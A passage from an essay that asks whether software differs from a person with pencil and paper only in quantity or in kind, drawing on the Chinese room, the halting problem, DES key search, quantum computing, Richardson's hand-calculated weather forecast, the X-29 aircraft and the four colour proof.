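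This answer isn't decisive. Defenders of the systems reply can say that a man who has memorised the program has two sets of abilities in one head, and that questions in English test only one of them. He says he has no idea when asked in English what he has just written, but he gives a sensible reply when asked in Chinese, although he doesn't know that he has done so. Searle assumes what he set out to prove if he counts only the English reply as showing what is understood in that head. Our intuitions about such a man are also poor evidence, because he would have to memorise 35 billion digits to run even the small language model in his head, which would make him unlike anyone we have met. Still, Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't explain why shuffling symbols should ever amount to understanding.

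Both sides agree that the man with his rules carries out every step and learns no Chinese. The same goes for chess. Turing advised that whoever worked his paper machine should be a chess player as well as a mathematician, but only to make the work go faster. A slower operator who had never heard of castling could have beaten Champernowne's wife by following the program and still have been unable to play on his own. So passing the first of the four tests, whether a human could carry out the steps, doesn't guarantee passing the third, whether a human could learn the skill.

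The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than 6, which is that software differs from a person with paper only in quantity in the *results* it can produce. If Searle is right, this covers nearly everything worth asking, because a program has no understanding that the man could lack. If the systems reply is right, the computer understands Chinese and the man with the rule book does not, although the man and his papers together do. This still isn't a difference in kind, because he could learn Chinese. A skill that a program had and no person could ever learn would be a difference in kind. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can come to understand anything that can be explained, which would rule out some such cases, but a person's ability to run any program is no evidence for this.

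Searle denied that computers understand stories. Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, doubted in *Machines and the Mental* (1985) that they even add. To add is to do something with numbers. The voltages inside a pocket calculator stand for numbers because people have decided to read them that way, and they mean nothing to the calculator. On this view, a person who uses a calculator does the adding herself, just as a merchant does with an abacus.

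If Dretske is right, software can't do anything that humans cannot, because it doesn't do things like adding by itself at all. He may be right about the meaning of "add", but that doesn't help an employer choose between a clerk and a program, because she wants the right total and the program produces it. His objection also applies to a clerk who works out sums in numerals she can't read by following rules about their shapes. Her totals will be correct, but she isn't adding in his sense either. This is another reason to confine the argument to results, where it is strong.

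### What no program can do

Some philosophers believe that people can do things that no program can. Their argument starts from a limit that Turing discovered in the same 1936 paper.

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program might search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than two, such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and stop when it finds some. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that there are none, which would mean that the program never stops, but nobody proved this until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. The problem of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will finish is called the halting problem, and it has no solution.

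Suppose someone had written a program *H* that takes the text of any program and some data, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop when run on that data. She could then use *H* to write another program, *D*. Given the text of a program, *D* uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it had its own text as data. If *H* reports that it would stop, *D* loops forever. If *H* reports that it would not, *D* stops at once. Now she gives *D* its own text. If *D* stops, *H* must have reported that it would not, and *H* was wrong. If *D* loops forever, *H* must have reported that it would stop, and *H* was wrong again. So no such program as *H* can exist.

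Turing's version of the halting problem concerned whether a machine would ever print a particular symbol, and later writers recast it in terms of stopping. Tasks that no program can do are common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, all possible programs can be put in a list, but no list can contain all the infinite decimals, so almost all infinite decimals have no program that prints them out. A faster computer or a larger memory would make no difference, because the proof already allows unlimited time and memory. A clerk following a fixed set of rules has the same limit, because a machine could follow her rules too.

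The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are not under this limit, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both relied on Gödel's theorem of 1931, which is closely related to Turing's result. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a statement that amounts to the claim that the rules can't prove it. The rules indeed can't prove it, so the statement is true. Lucas argued that a mathematician can see that it is true, so she can do something that a machine working by those rules cannot. He concluded that her mind is not a machine, since the same argument applies to any machine proposed as a model of it. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce.

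The standard reply is that the mathematician can see only that the statement is true *if* the rules never lead to a contradiction, and a machine working by the rules can prove that much as well. To conclude that the statement is true, she has to know that the rules are consistent. She may be confident of that for elementary arithmetic, but a set of rules that captured everything a human mathematician could prove would be enormously complicated, and nobody has shown that she could tell whether it was consistent. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradicting themselves, but this hardly shows that they have minds of a higher type.

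Turing had already considered the objection in 1950. He remarked that people often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to be very pleased when a machine must give one. A person who finds a question that defeats one machine has also not beaten every machine, since another might answer it. In 1936, however, Turing had allowed that people might be able to find as many digits as they liked of a sequence that no program can compute, provided that they kept inventing essentially new methods. Nobody knows whether people can keep doing this without end, and Lucas and Penrose needed a proof that they can.

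If they were right, people and software would differ in kind, but in people's favour. A mathematician who could see truths that no program could reach could still do what the program does with a pencil, so premises 1 to 5 would not be affected.

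## Searching for a secret key: when a difference in speed becomes very large

The pencil-and-paper argument gives the clerk as much time as she needs, and many people feel that this concedes too much. If a job would take her longer than the Sun will shine, saying that she could do it, only more slowly, sounds unconvincing. The American computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection precise in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). His field, complexity theory, studies how much time and memory problems require. He grants that the difference between ten seconds and twenty is a matter for engineers, but says that complexity theory deals with gaps "so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well", such as the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

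He also shows that ignoring such gaps makes the question of whether a program could hold a conversation trivial. Any conversation that two people could actually have is finite, so someone could, in principle, list every possible conversation with a sensible next reply at each point. A program that only looked up replies in this list would converse as well as a person. The list would not fit into the observable universe, but anyone who ignores all limits on time and materials has to accept that such a program is possible.

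### How work grows

Complexity theorists look at how the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, so twice as many digits means four times the work. Growth like *n*, *n*² or *n*³ is called polynomial. Trying every setting of a row of *n* switches takes 2*ⁿ* steps, so each extra switch doubles the work, and this growth is exponential. At a million steps a second, the two compare as follows:

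| Size *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2*ⁿ* steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 30 | 0.0009 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.004 seconds | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 0.01 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A computer a million times faster would finish the search for sixty switches in about two weeks. For eighty switches it would again need 37,000 years, so the extra speed offsets only twenty more switches.

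Theorists usually call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. Aaronson admits that these labels could mislead, since a method taking 1.00000001*ⁿ* steps would be much faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but he says they have fitted practical experience remarkably often. He values the distinction because it hardly depends on the machine's design. By contrast, a newer computer can erase the difference between *n* steps and 2*n*.

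### Fifty-six ones and zeros

The American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It scrambles a message according to a secret key of 56 ones and zeros. Someone without the key can try keys one after another, unscrambling the message with each and checking whether the result makes sense. This is like searching for the bicycle lock's combination, but with 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, from the American government's standards institute, NIST, a searcher has to try half of them on average.

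A person could try a key on paper, because DES works by looking up, swapping and combining ones and zeros. Shirriff managed about two thirds of a Bitcoin hash a day, so one key a day is a reasonable guess. At that rate, one person would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ years to try every key. The search is cumulative and easy to share, since a key ruled out by one person is ruled out for everybody. If all eight billion people alive did nothing else, they would finish in about 25,000 years, roughly five times as long as people have been writing.

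In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built a search machine to show that DES was no longer safe. It took less than a year and under $250,000 to build from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. According to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, the machine had more than 37,000 search units running at once, and the computer applied a stricter test to any key that passed the units' own test. The EFF reported that the machine decrypted the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys" after 56 hours, trying over 88 billion keys a second.

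Finding the key in 56 hours took some luck, since at that speed the machine would have checked only a quarter of the keys in that time and would have needed nine and a half days to check them all. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that in 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together solved another challenge in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

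Matching the speed of the 1998 machine would take 7.6 × 10¹⁵ people, each trying one key a day, which is nearly a million times the population of the Earth. Humans therefore fail the second test, whether they could carry out the steps in the time available. They pass the first, because each search unit did what a clerk would do: take a key, unscramble the text with it, check the result, and take the next key. The machine differs from humans only in quantity under the strict definition, which allows any number of people.

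### What a constant factor buys

A factor of 7.6 × 10¹⁵ is vast, but it is not a difference in kind by Aaronson's argument, which concerns the gap between polynomial and exponential growth. The clerk's work and the machine's grow in the same way: with a key of *n* bits (ones and zeros), both need up to 2ⁿ trials. The machine does each trial faster by the same factor, whatever the length of the key. Theorists call this a constant factor and mostly ignore it when they sort problems into complexity classes, which group problems by how the work grows. The classes are therefore the same for a person with paper as for an ordinary computer.

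Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so even a huge increase in speed adds surprisingly few bits to the length of key that can be searched. A person trying one key a day for 45 years could try every 14-bit key. The EFF's machine could try every key of nearly 67 bits in the same time, so its speed adds about 53 bits. The Bitcoin chips were about 10¹⁸ times as fast as Shirriff, and a speedup of that size adds about 60 bits.

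Anyone with a secret can defeat this advantage by choosing a longer key. In 2001 the American government approved a successor to DES with keys of at least 128 bits, which allow at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. NIST's *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security* calculates that a machine able to find a DES key in one second would take about 149 trillion years to find a 128-bit key. This is more than ten thousand times the age of the universe, and the clerk would take far longer, so neither would ever read the message.

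Aaronson lists an objection to his own field that seems to support treating a very large difference in speed as a difference in kind. Statements about how work grows need not imply anything about the sizes people actually care about. For a 56-bit DES key, the constant factor made the difference between nine days for the machine and 25,000 years for the whole human race. This is a good reason to take constant factors seriously, as banks that relied on DES had to, but it doesn't make the machine's advantage a difference in kind. Without growth rates to mark the boundary, one would have to pick a number, perhaps a thousand or a billion, above which more speed counts as something new. Any such number would be arbitrary, and the same program could pass it just by running on a better chip.

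Exponential gaps do arise when two performers use different methods, and then the one that is slower at each step can finish first. A child can multiply two twenty-digit numbers by long multiplication in an afternoon, with 400 small multiplications and some adding. A computer that did a billion additions a second, but could multiply only by repeated addition, might need three thousand years. Aaronson gives an example in which people had the better method. A standard logic program of the time, if asked whether 1,001 pigeons could fit into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each, would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. A person sees at once that there is one pigeon too many. But a programmer can add an instruction to count the pigeons, just as a child can learn long multiplication, because both people and machines can use a method once somebody has written it down.

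### Quantum computers

A quantum computer is one kind of machine whose advantage over the clerk may grow with the size of the problem. It stores information in qubits, which can be atoms, photons or tiny electrical circuits. A row of *n* ordinary bits is always in one of 2*ⁿ* arrangements, but to describe *n* qubits, a physicist generally needs a number, called an amplitude, for each arrangement. The amplitudes determine how likely each arrangement is to appear when someone measures the qubits. They can be positive or negative, so the amplitudes of different routes to the same result can cancel out.

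In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to use this to break RSA, a system that protects much of the traffic on the internet. RSA relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Shor's method turns the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern. If the product is 15, we can choose another number, say 7, keep multiplying by it, and write down only the remainder after dividing by 15. This gives 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15, and those are the primes.

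For a product of 617 digits, a common size for RSA, the pattern is far too long to write out. A quantum computer can prepare its qubits so that all the exponents are present together, each with its own amplitude. It then combines the amplitudes so that results unrelated to the length of the pattern mostly cancel. A measurement gives only one result, but some ordinary arithmetic is likely to recover the length from it. Some starting numbers fail, and the method then needs a different one. The work grows polynomially with the number of digits, much more slowly than with the best known ordinary methods.

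The clerk could also follow Shor's instructions by calculating all the amplitudes by hand and throwing dice to choose a result. But each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Ten qubits need 1,024, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. She could save paper by recalculating numbers whenever she needed them, but the work would take longer. Aaronson points out that quantum computers don't change which problems a machine can solve if it has unlimited time. So this is still a difference in quantity by the strict definition, although it is the best case for calling such a difference qualitative.

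This gap also separates quantum computers from ordinary ones. A program on ordinary chips would have to calculate the same amplitudes as the clerk, and could handle only a few dozen more qubits before it was overwhelmed. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly, and somebody may yet find a way. Quantum computers also wouldn't be much faster at everything. The best general quantum method for finding a secret key takes about the square root of the usual number of trials, which is still some 2⁶⁴ steps for a 128-bit key.

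No existing quantum computer can break RSA at the usual key size, but estimates of what it would take have fallen quickly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), by Craig Gidney of Google, lowered the estimate from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under a million, running for less than a week. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates about 102,000 for one of its faster designs. The 10,000 in its title is a minimum for running Shor's algorithm, rather than for breaking RSA at this size. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by a team led by the French company Alice & Bob, gives the lowest of these estimates for RSA, at 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days.

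The last figure depends on qubits that go a hundred years without one common type of error. If they went about an hour without one, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that the company has reached 44 minutes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns more generally that some designs with fewer qubits need connections so complicated that a larger, simpler machine may be easier to build.

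Existing machines are much smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits. In October 2026 Quantinuum announced that Helios could store information with about five errors per million rounds of checking. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that a simple operation between two protected qubits went wrong about seven times in 100,000. Gidney cites an earlier estimate that factoring an RSA number would take three billion operations, which would produce about 200,000 errors at that rate. Quantinuum (2026) plans a fully error-corrected machine for 2029.

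Quantum computers may already be far faster than ordinary ones at some artificial tasks. IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a calculation on 70 protected qubits in about fifteen minutes and said that leading simulation methods would take infeasibly long. The clerk, writing one number every ten seconds, would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁴ years just to write down once the 2⁷⁰ amplitudes that describe 70 qubits. IBM's comparison covers only methods known today, and the calculation was done to test the machine, not because anyone needed the result.

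### A game that more time doesn't help with

Quantum physics also provides an advantage unrelated to speed. In the Mermin–Peres game, two partners, Alice and Bob, play against a referee. They can agree on any plan beforehand but can't communicate once the game starts. The referee randomly picks a row of a three-by-three square for Alice and a column for Bob, and neither learns the other's. Alice fills her row with +1s and −1s that multiply to +1, and Bob fills his column with +1s and −1s that multiply to −1. They win if they put the same number in the cell where the row and column cross.

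The obvious plan is to agree on a complete square in advance. *The Mermin-Peres Magic Square Game With Three or More Players* (2026) gives the short proof that this can't always work. If every row multiplies to +1, then so do all nine cells together. If every column multiplies to −1, then the nine cells multiply to −1. No square can do both, so the best that the partners can manage is a square with one bad cell:

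| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | −1 | Alice +1, Bob −1 |

They lose only when the referee picks the third row and third column, so they win eight times in nine. Throwing dice together to choose among several such squares doesn't help, because each square fails for at least one choice of row and column, and the average win rate can't be higher than that of the best square.

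Alice and Bob can win every time if they share two pairs of entangled particles, with each player keeping one particle from each pair. Measurements on entangled particles give results that match more closely than any agreement made in advance could explain. Each cell of the square stands for a measurement. Alice makes the three measurements in her row, and Bob makes the three in his column. According to quantum theory, Alice's results always multiply to +1, Bob's always multiply to −1, and the two always agree in the shared cell. The proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that all nine numbers are settled in advance. A player can make the three measurements in one row or column together, but nobody can make all nine together, and the players never need a complete square. *Extending and Characterizing Quantum Magic Games* (2012) calls this by its usual name, "quantum pseudo-telepathy",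 although the particles carry no message between the players.

Xu, Zhen and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Demonstration of Quantum Pseudotelepathy*, played the game with pairs of photons. They won 93.84 per cent of 1,075,930 rounds, while the limit for players without entanglement is 88.89 per cent. They won more than 91 per cent of rounds for each of the nine combinations of row and column, and lost the others because their equipment was imperfect. The result assumes that the photons they detected were typical of all those they produced, and that no signal passed between the two sides. To avoid these assumptions, they would need to place the players further apart and detect more than 87.5 per cent of the photons. Other physicists have already avoided them in simpler experiments on entanglement, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome here.

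Two clerks with paper can win no more than eight times in nine, however long they plan and however many advisers they have. This is a difference in kind by the strict definition. It doesn't contradict the pencil-and-paper argument, which concerns a single clerk who has all the data. The two clerks sometimes lose because one sees only the row and the other only the column, whereas a clerk who saw both could easily fill in matching answers.

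But the difference comes from the equipment, not from software. If two ordinary computers replaced the clerks and couldn't communicate, no program could raise their chance of winning above eight in nine. Two people with no mathematical training could win if they had the particles and detectors, because they could read the answers off the equipment. The fourth test is whether a task depends on what the performer is made of, and this task depends on what equipment the performers have.

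It may not matter that a future computer could have entangled particles in its own memory while a person would always have to carry them in a box. Clark and Chalmers thought that Otto's notebook could be part of his mind, and if the particles count as part of the computer, it is hard to see why they shouldn't count as part of Alice when she uses them just as reliably. If they are only equipment, then the computer and Alice are both using equipment. *Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution Based on the Mermin-Peres Magic Square Game* (Zhen, Mao and colleagues, 2023) proposes the game as a way for two users to create a shared secret key.

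## Weather forecasts and other tasks with a deadline

A search for a secret key finds the same key however long it takes, but some tasks have a deadline. A forecast of Tuesday's weather that is ready on Thursday is useless as a forecast, even if every figure in it is right. Such tasks are a problem for the pencil-and-paper argument, which depends on people having as long as they need.

### Six weeks of work for six hours of weather

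The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson first calculated a weather forecast by hand during the First World War. Forecasters in London used an index of old weather maps to find past days that resembled the present one, and expected the weather to develop as it had then. Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, pointed out that astronomers predict the positions of the planets by calculating from the laws of motion, not by looking for a past night when the planets were all in the same places. He proposed to do the same calculation for the air.

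Richardson divided the atmosphere into columns about 200 kilometres across and each column into five layers. He described the air at each point with seven numbers: its pressure, temperature, density, water content and speed in three directions. The laws of physics give the rate at which each number changes. For example, if the wind brings more air into a column than it takes out, the column gets heavier and the pressure at the ground rises. Richardson multiplied each rate by a short interval of time and added the result to the old number. This gave him a new set of numbers, from which he could repeat the calculation. He called this a "marching" problem, like working out the path of a stone from the way someone throws it.

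Richardson chose 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910 for his trial forecast because he knew of no other moment with such complete observations. He calculated the change in pressure over six hours in one column of air over central Europe, and the change in wind in another. He did the work in France between 1916 and 1918, while driving an ambulance. The manuscript went missing during a battle in 1917 and turned up months later under a heap of coal.

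Richardson wrote that it took him "the best part of six weeks" to draw up the forms and fill them in for the first time. Lynch (2006), in a chapter also called *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, argues that these can't have been ordinary working weeks. Richardson thought that a practised person might work ten times as fast as he had, and that 32 such people could do the job in three hours. That makes 96 hours for one practised person and 960 for Richardson, or 40 days of working around the clock. Lynch thinks Richardson more likely worked about ten hours a week for two years.

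Richardson calculated that the air pressure over Bavaria would rise by 145 millibars in six hours, an absurd increase of about a seventh. The barometer there had hardly moved. He blamed the wind measurements, and showed that those from three balloon stations, in Hamburg, Strasbourg and Vienna, alone implied a rise of about 60 millibars.

Richardson took only one step, which rules out another popular explanation discussed in American Scientist, that errors multiplied from step to step because the steps were too long. Lynch traces the error to gravity waves, which are rapid oscillations of the air that travel at speeds comparable to the speed of sound. They have little effect on the weather, but they make the pressure rise and fall quickly. In Richardson's data the winds and pressures did not quite balance, so his figures described an atmosphere with very large gravity waves. He correctly calculated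 how fast the pressure would be changing at that instant, but then assumed that it would keep changing at that rate for six hours. Lynch compares this to measuring the water rising by a metre a second as a wave reaches a beach, and concluding that high tide will be 21.6 kilometres up.

Lynch repeated the forecast on a computer. With Richardson's data, the computer produced almost the same absurd figures. When Lynch filtered the fast waves out of the data, the predicted pressure change fell to less than a millibar, close to what the barometers had shown. The original forecast therefore failed because of the fast waves in the data, not because a person did the sums.

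### Dividing the map among workers

The forecast would still have been far too late. Richardson hoped that calculations might one day run "faster than the weather advances" and cost less than the losses they prevented. He estimated that if each step covered three hours, 32 people could keep two columns up to date. He multiplied 32 by the 2,000 columns where he thought the weather was changeable enough to need calculating, and got 64,000 people.

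He imagined them in a round hall like a theatre, with a map of the world painted on its walls. England is in the gallery, Australia in the dress circle and the Antarctic in the pit. Each person works on one equation, or part of one, for the piece of the map where they sit, and small illuminated signs show the results to the neighbours who need them. From a pulpit on a tall pillar, the man in charge shines a rosy light on regions that are ahead and a blue light on those behind.

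Richardson underestimated how many people he would need. He counted 3,200 columns for the whole globe, but the Earth's surface has room for about 12,750 squares with sides of 200 kilometres. At sixteen people per column, the work would need 204,000 people. His time steps were also too long. A gravity wave crosses one of these squares in about ten minutes, and a calculation with much longer steps soon produces nonsense. With steps of a quarter of an hour, the hall would have needed twelve times as many people, or nearly two and a half million, which is as many as some armies have had but more than any office.

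Even a large number of workers might not have been enough, however. The people in the hall working on Vienna can calculate at the same time as the people working on Paris. But nobody can start on the figures for noon until the figures for the morning are finished, because the noon calculation starts from them.

The steps of a serial task must be done one after another, so adding workers doesn't shorten it. Finding a DES key is hardly serial at all, because the work is easy to share out. At the other extreme is a chain of a thousand hashes, each calculated from the one before. At Shirriff's speed, one person would need about two years to finish the chain, and a million people would need nearly as long, because nobody could begin the second hash until the first was done.

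Most tasks are somewhere in between. If one person needs *T* hours and a fraction *s* of the work has to be done in order, then *n* people need at least

time = *sT* + (1 − *s*)*T*/*n*.

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. As *n* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first part stays the same. For two of Richardson's columns, *T* is 96 hours, so his figure of 32 people working for three hours assumes that *s* is zero and nobody has to wait for anybody else. If a twentieth of the work had to be done in order, that part alone would take 4.8 hours, and no number of people could calculate a three-hour step of the forecast within three hours.

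Quarter-hour steps make this much harder. A person who takes ten seconds over each operation can do only ninety in a row in 15 minutes. Richardson's method filled 23 forms, and many entries depended on earlier ones. Rearranging the work might have shortened these sequences, but it is doubtful that any number of people in the hall could have completed his full method in time.

### From ENIAC to machine learning

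People might have kept up with a simpler method, and the first electronic computer to forecast the weather, the American army's thirty-ton ENIAC, used one. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes how five meteorologists worked with it in Aberdeen, Maryland, for 33 days and nights from March 1950, punching about 100,000 cards. One of them, Jule Charney, had simplified the equations to remove gravity waves. The version they used treated the atmosphere as a single layer and calculated how the wind carried swirling air. Without the fast gravity waves, they could use longer time steps.

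They made four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC. Each took about 24 hours to calculate, so the calculations could just keep pace with the weather if the machine didn't break down. According to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, the first forecast took longer because ENIAC broke down several times.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had started the project, estimated that the same calculations would have taken one person five years by hand, or 10,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. If the work could be divided well, about 420 people at a time, working in shifts around the clock, could have finished it in a day. So in 1950 a large office might have met the same deadline as the fastest available computer.

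The forecasts were useful but not very good. Lynch compared them with modern reconstructions of the weather on those days and found that only one had clearly smaller errors than a forecast of no change. But three of the four were much better than a no-change forecast at predicting how steeply conditions varied from place to place, which matters more to meteorologists.

Within two years, Charney's group could make the same forecast on a new machine in five minutes. Lynch later ran the main calculation on a laptop in about three hundredths of a second. Accuracy has improved more slowly than speed. According to ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022), forecasts have gained about a day of useful range each decade.

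The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs two kinds of forecasting system. Its Integrated Forecasting System works from physical equations, as Richardson did. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in daily use since February 2025, learned from an archive of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. This makes it more like the old map index than Richardson's method, although it doesn't search for a matching day.

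ECMWF says the AIFS produces a fifteen-day forecast in minutes. If it takes ten minutes, it runs over two thousand times as fast as the weather. When the AIFS came into service, ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed the best physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) found that the AIFS's medium-range errors were 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the centre's physics-based system for most variables.

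These are the centre's figures for its own systems, but it has little reason to favour one over the other. Since July 2025 it has also run the AIFS as a set of 51 slightly different forecasts, which show users how far the weather might depart from the most likely outcome. The 51 forecasts can run separately, so a crowd could share them out, but each would still have to be finished before the weather it describes.

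### An aircraft that no pilot could hold steady

People have hours or days to produce a weather forecast, but some control systems have to respond within a fraction of a second, and adding more people does not help meet that deadline.

The Grumman X-29 was an American research aircraft with wings that swept forward and small control surfaces, called canards, in front of them. Two X-29s flew between 1984 and 1992. An ordinary aircraft is stable: if a gust lifts its nose, the tail tends to bring it back down. According to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft*, this stability adds drag, because the tail has to push down while the wing pushes up. The X-29's designers gave up this stability, so if the aircraft's nose rose a little, it would keep rising, faster and faster. Three digital computers monitored the aircraft's speed and position and adjusted the control surfaces with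 up to forty commands a second.

Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian quoted in SouthGATV's *Grumman X-29*, called the aircraft literally "unflyable" without a digital computer, and said its engineers had concluded that it would break up around the pilot if all three computers failed together. According to MiGFlug's *Grumman X-29*, a pilot takes some tenths of a second to react, and the X-29 could go out of control in less. MiGFlug is a commercial site, and engineering data would be better evidence, but this explanation fits what NASA reports about the control system.

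Anyone can test the principle with a broom and a pencil. A stick balanced on end over a still hand starts to fall, and at first its lean doubles at regular intervals. For a uniform stick of length *L*, with *g* the strength of gravity, the interval is

doubling time = 0.69 × √(2*L*/3*g*).

The lean doubles in about 0.2 seconds for a broom 1.2 metres long and in about 0.08 seconds for an 18-centimetre pencil. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to notice the lean and move her hand, the broom's lean doubles in that time, and she can still save it. The pencil's lean grows about sixfold, and she has almost certainly lost it. If a machine corrected the pencil every fortieth of a second, the lean would grow by only a quarter between corrections.

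Forty pilots taking turns could not control the X-29. If each gave one command a second, together they would match the computers' forty commands a second, but each pilot would be responding to what the aircraft had been doing some tenths of a second earlier. Adding pilots doesn't shorten the delay between seeing a movement and answering it. The pilots also couldn't work out the commands beforehand, because nobody knows when the next gust will come, and each correction depends on what the last one did.

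### Is being late only a difference in quantity?

Charney told the National Academy of Sciences that it hardly mattered that a 24-hour forecast had taken 24 hours to make, because that was "purely a technological problem". The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes, who had proposed calculating the weather before Richardson tried it, took a similar view. Lynch reports that Bjerknes expected the calculation to take longer than the weather itself took to develop, but thought it would be a victory for science as soon as the results agreed with the facts. Bjerknes compared the work to boring a tunnel, which may take years and which some of the workers may not live to see finished, but which later travellers will still go through by express train.

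The same could be said of the X-29. If engineers slowed a flight simulator to a tenth of its normal speed, a good pilot might well hold the aircraft steady. He would be making the same kind of corrections as the computers, so he lacks only speed in the real aircraft, which is a difference of quantity.

The reply is that what someone can do depends on what counts as success. A beginner who can find every note of a waltz on the piano, at one note a minute, can't play the waltz. If someone's hand reaches the right place after the ball has gone past, she has missed it, and it would be odd to say that she caught it slowly. Holding an aircraft steady means keeping it under control, so a pilot whose correction comes too late has failed, even if it would have been perfect half a second earlier. The slow simulator gives him a different and easier task.

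Charney and Bjerknes were right about their own task. They wanted to show that physics could predict the weather, and a calculation that agrees with the facts shows this even if it finishes late. A captain deciding whether to leave port needs the answer before she sails, so the same calculation doesn't help her decide if it finishes after that.

This reply could prove too much, because anyone could turn a difference in speed into a difference in ability by adding a deadline. For instance, no human could multiply two eight-digit numbers in a millionth of a second, but only because someone chose that deadline to make them fail. The relevant cases are those where something outside the comparison sets the deadline, such as an approaching storm or a gust of wind.

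Even then, people often have some choice. The X-29's designers chose to build an unstable aircraft, and a pilot could fly a stable one without a computer's help. NASA reports that the X-29 was very manoeuvrable but did not show the overall drag reduction that earlier studies had predicted. Without computers, people could not have used this fighter design but could still have flown others.

The second of the four tests, whether humans could do the task in the time available, decides these cases. People pass the first test because a clerk could carry out each step of a forecast or a flight correction. With enough workers, they might also pass the second for ENIAC's forecasts, where the machine differs from people only in quantity. But no number of people, however long they trained, could correct the X-29's flight in time. By the strict definition, this is a difference in kind from people with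 hand tools, as it was with the rocket. The same is true of Tetris if the task is to fit a shape into a gap before it lands, not just to turn it. The pilot lacks only speed, as the jumper lacks only strength, but neither can make up for it with patience or help.

The advantage comes more from fast electronics than from software. A clerk following the X-29's program with a pencil would be too slow to help the pilot. The aircraft also had analog backup circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages instead of following a program step by step. These circuits took over if two of the digital computers failed.

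## Proofs that no person can read through

Since 1976, people have used computers to produce proofs that nobody has read from beginning to end. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model produced one for the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematics would otherwise seem an unpromising place to look for something that only software can do, because a person with a pencil can take as long as she likes over a proof.

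Mathematicians need to find a proof and check that each step follows, but they also want to understand why the theorem is true. Checking a short proof gives them that understanding. Euclid, for example, showed that the prime numbers never run out by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and check each step.

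### Four colours

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties different. He wondered whether this was true of every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, but later mathematicians kept Kempe's approach.

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are enough for any smaller map. If our map had a country with only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for it, so the map wouldn't need five. An arrangement of countries is called reducible if the smallest counterexample can't contain it. Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer,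 so Kempe only had to show that each of these cases was reducible. His mistake was in the case of five neighbours.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, replaced that case with a list of larger arrangements, 1,834 in the published version. They had to prove that a smallest counterexample would contain at least one of these arrangements, and that every one was reducible.

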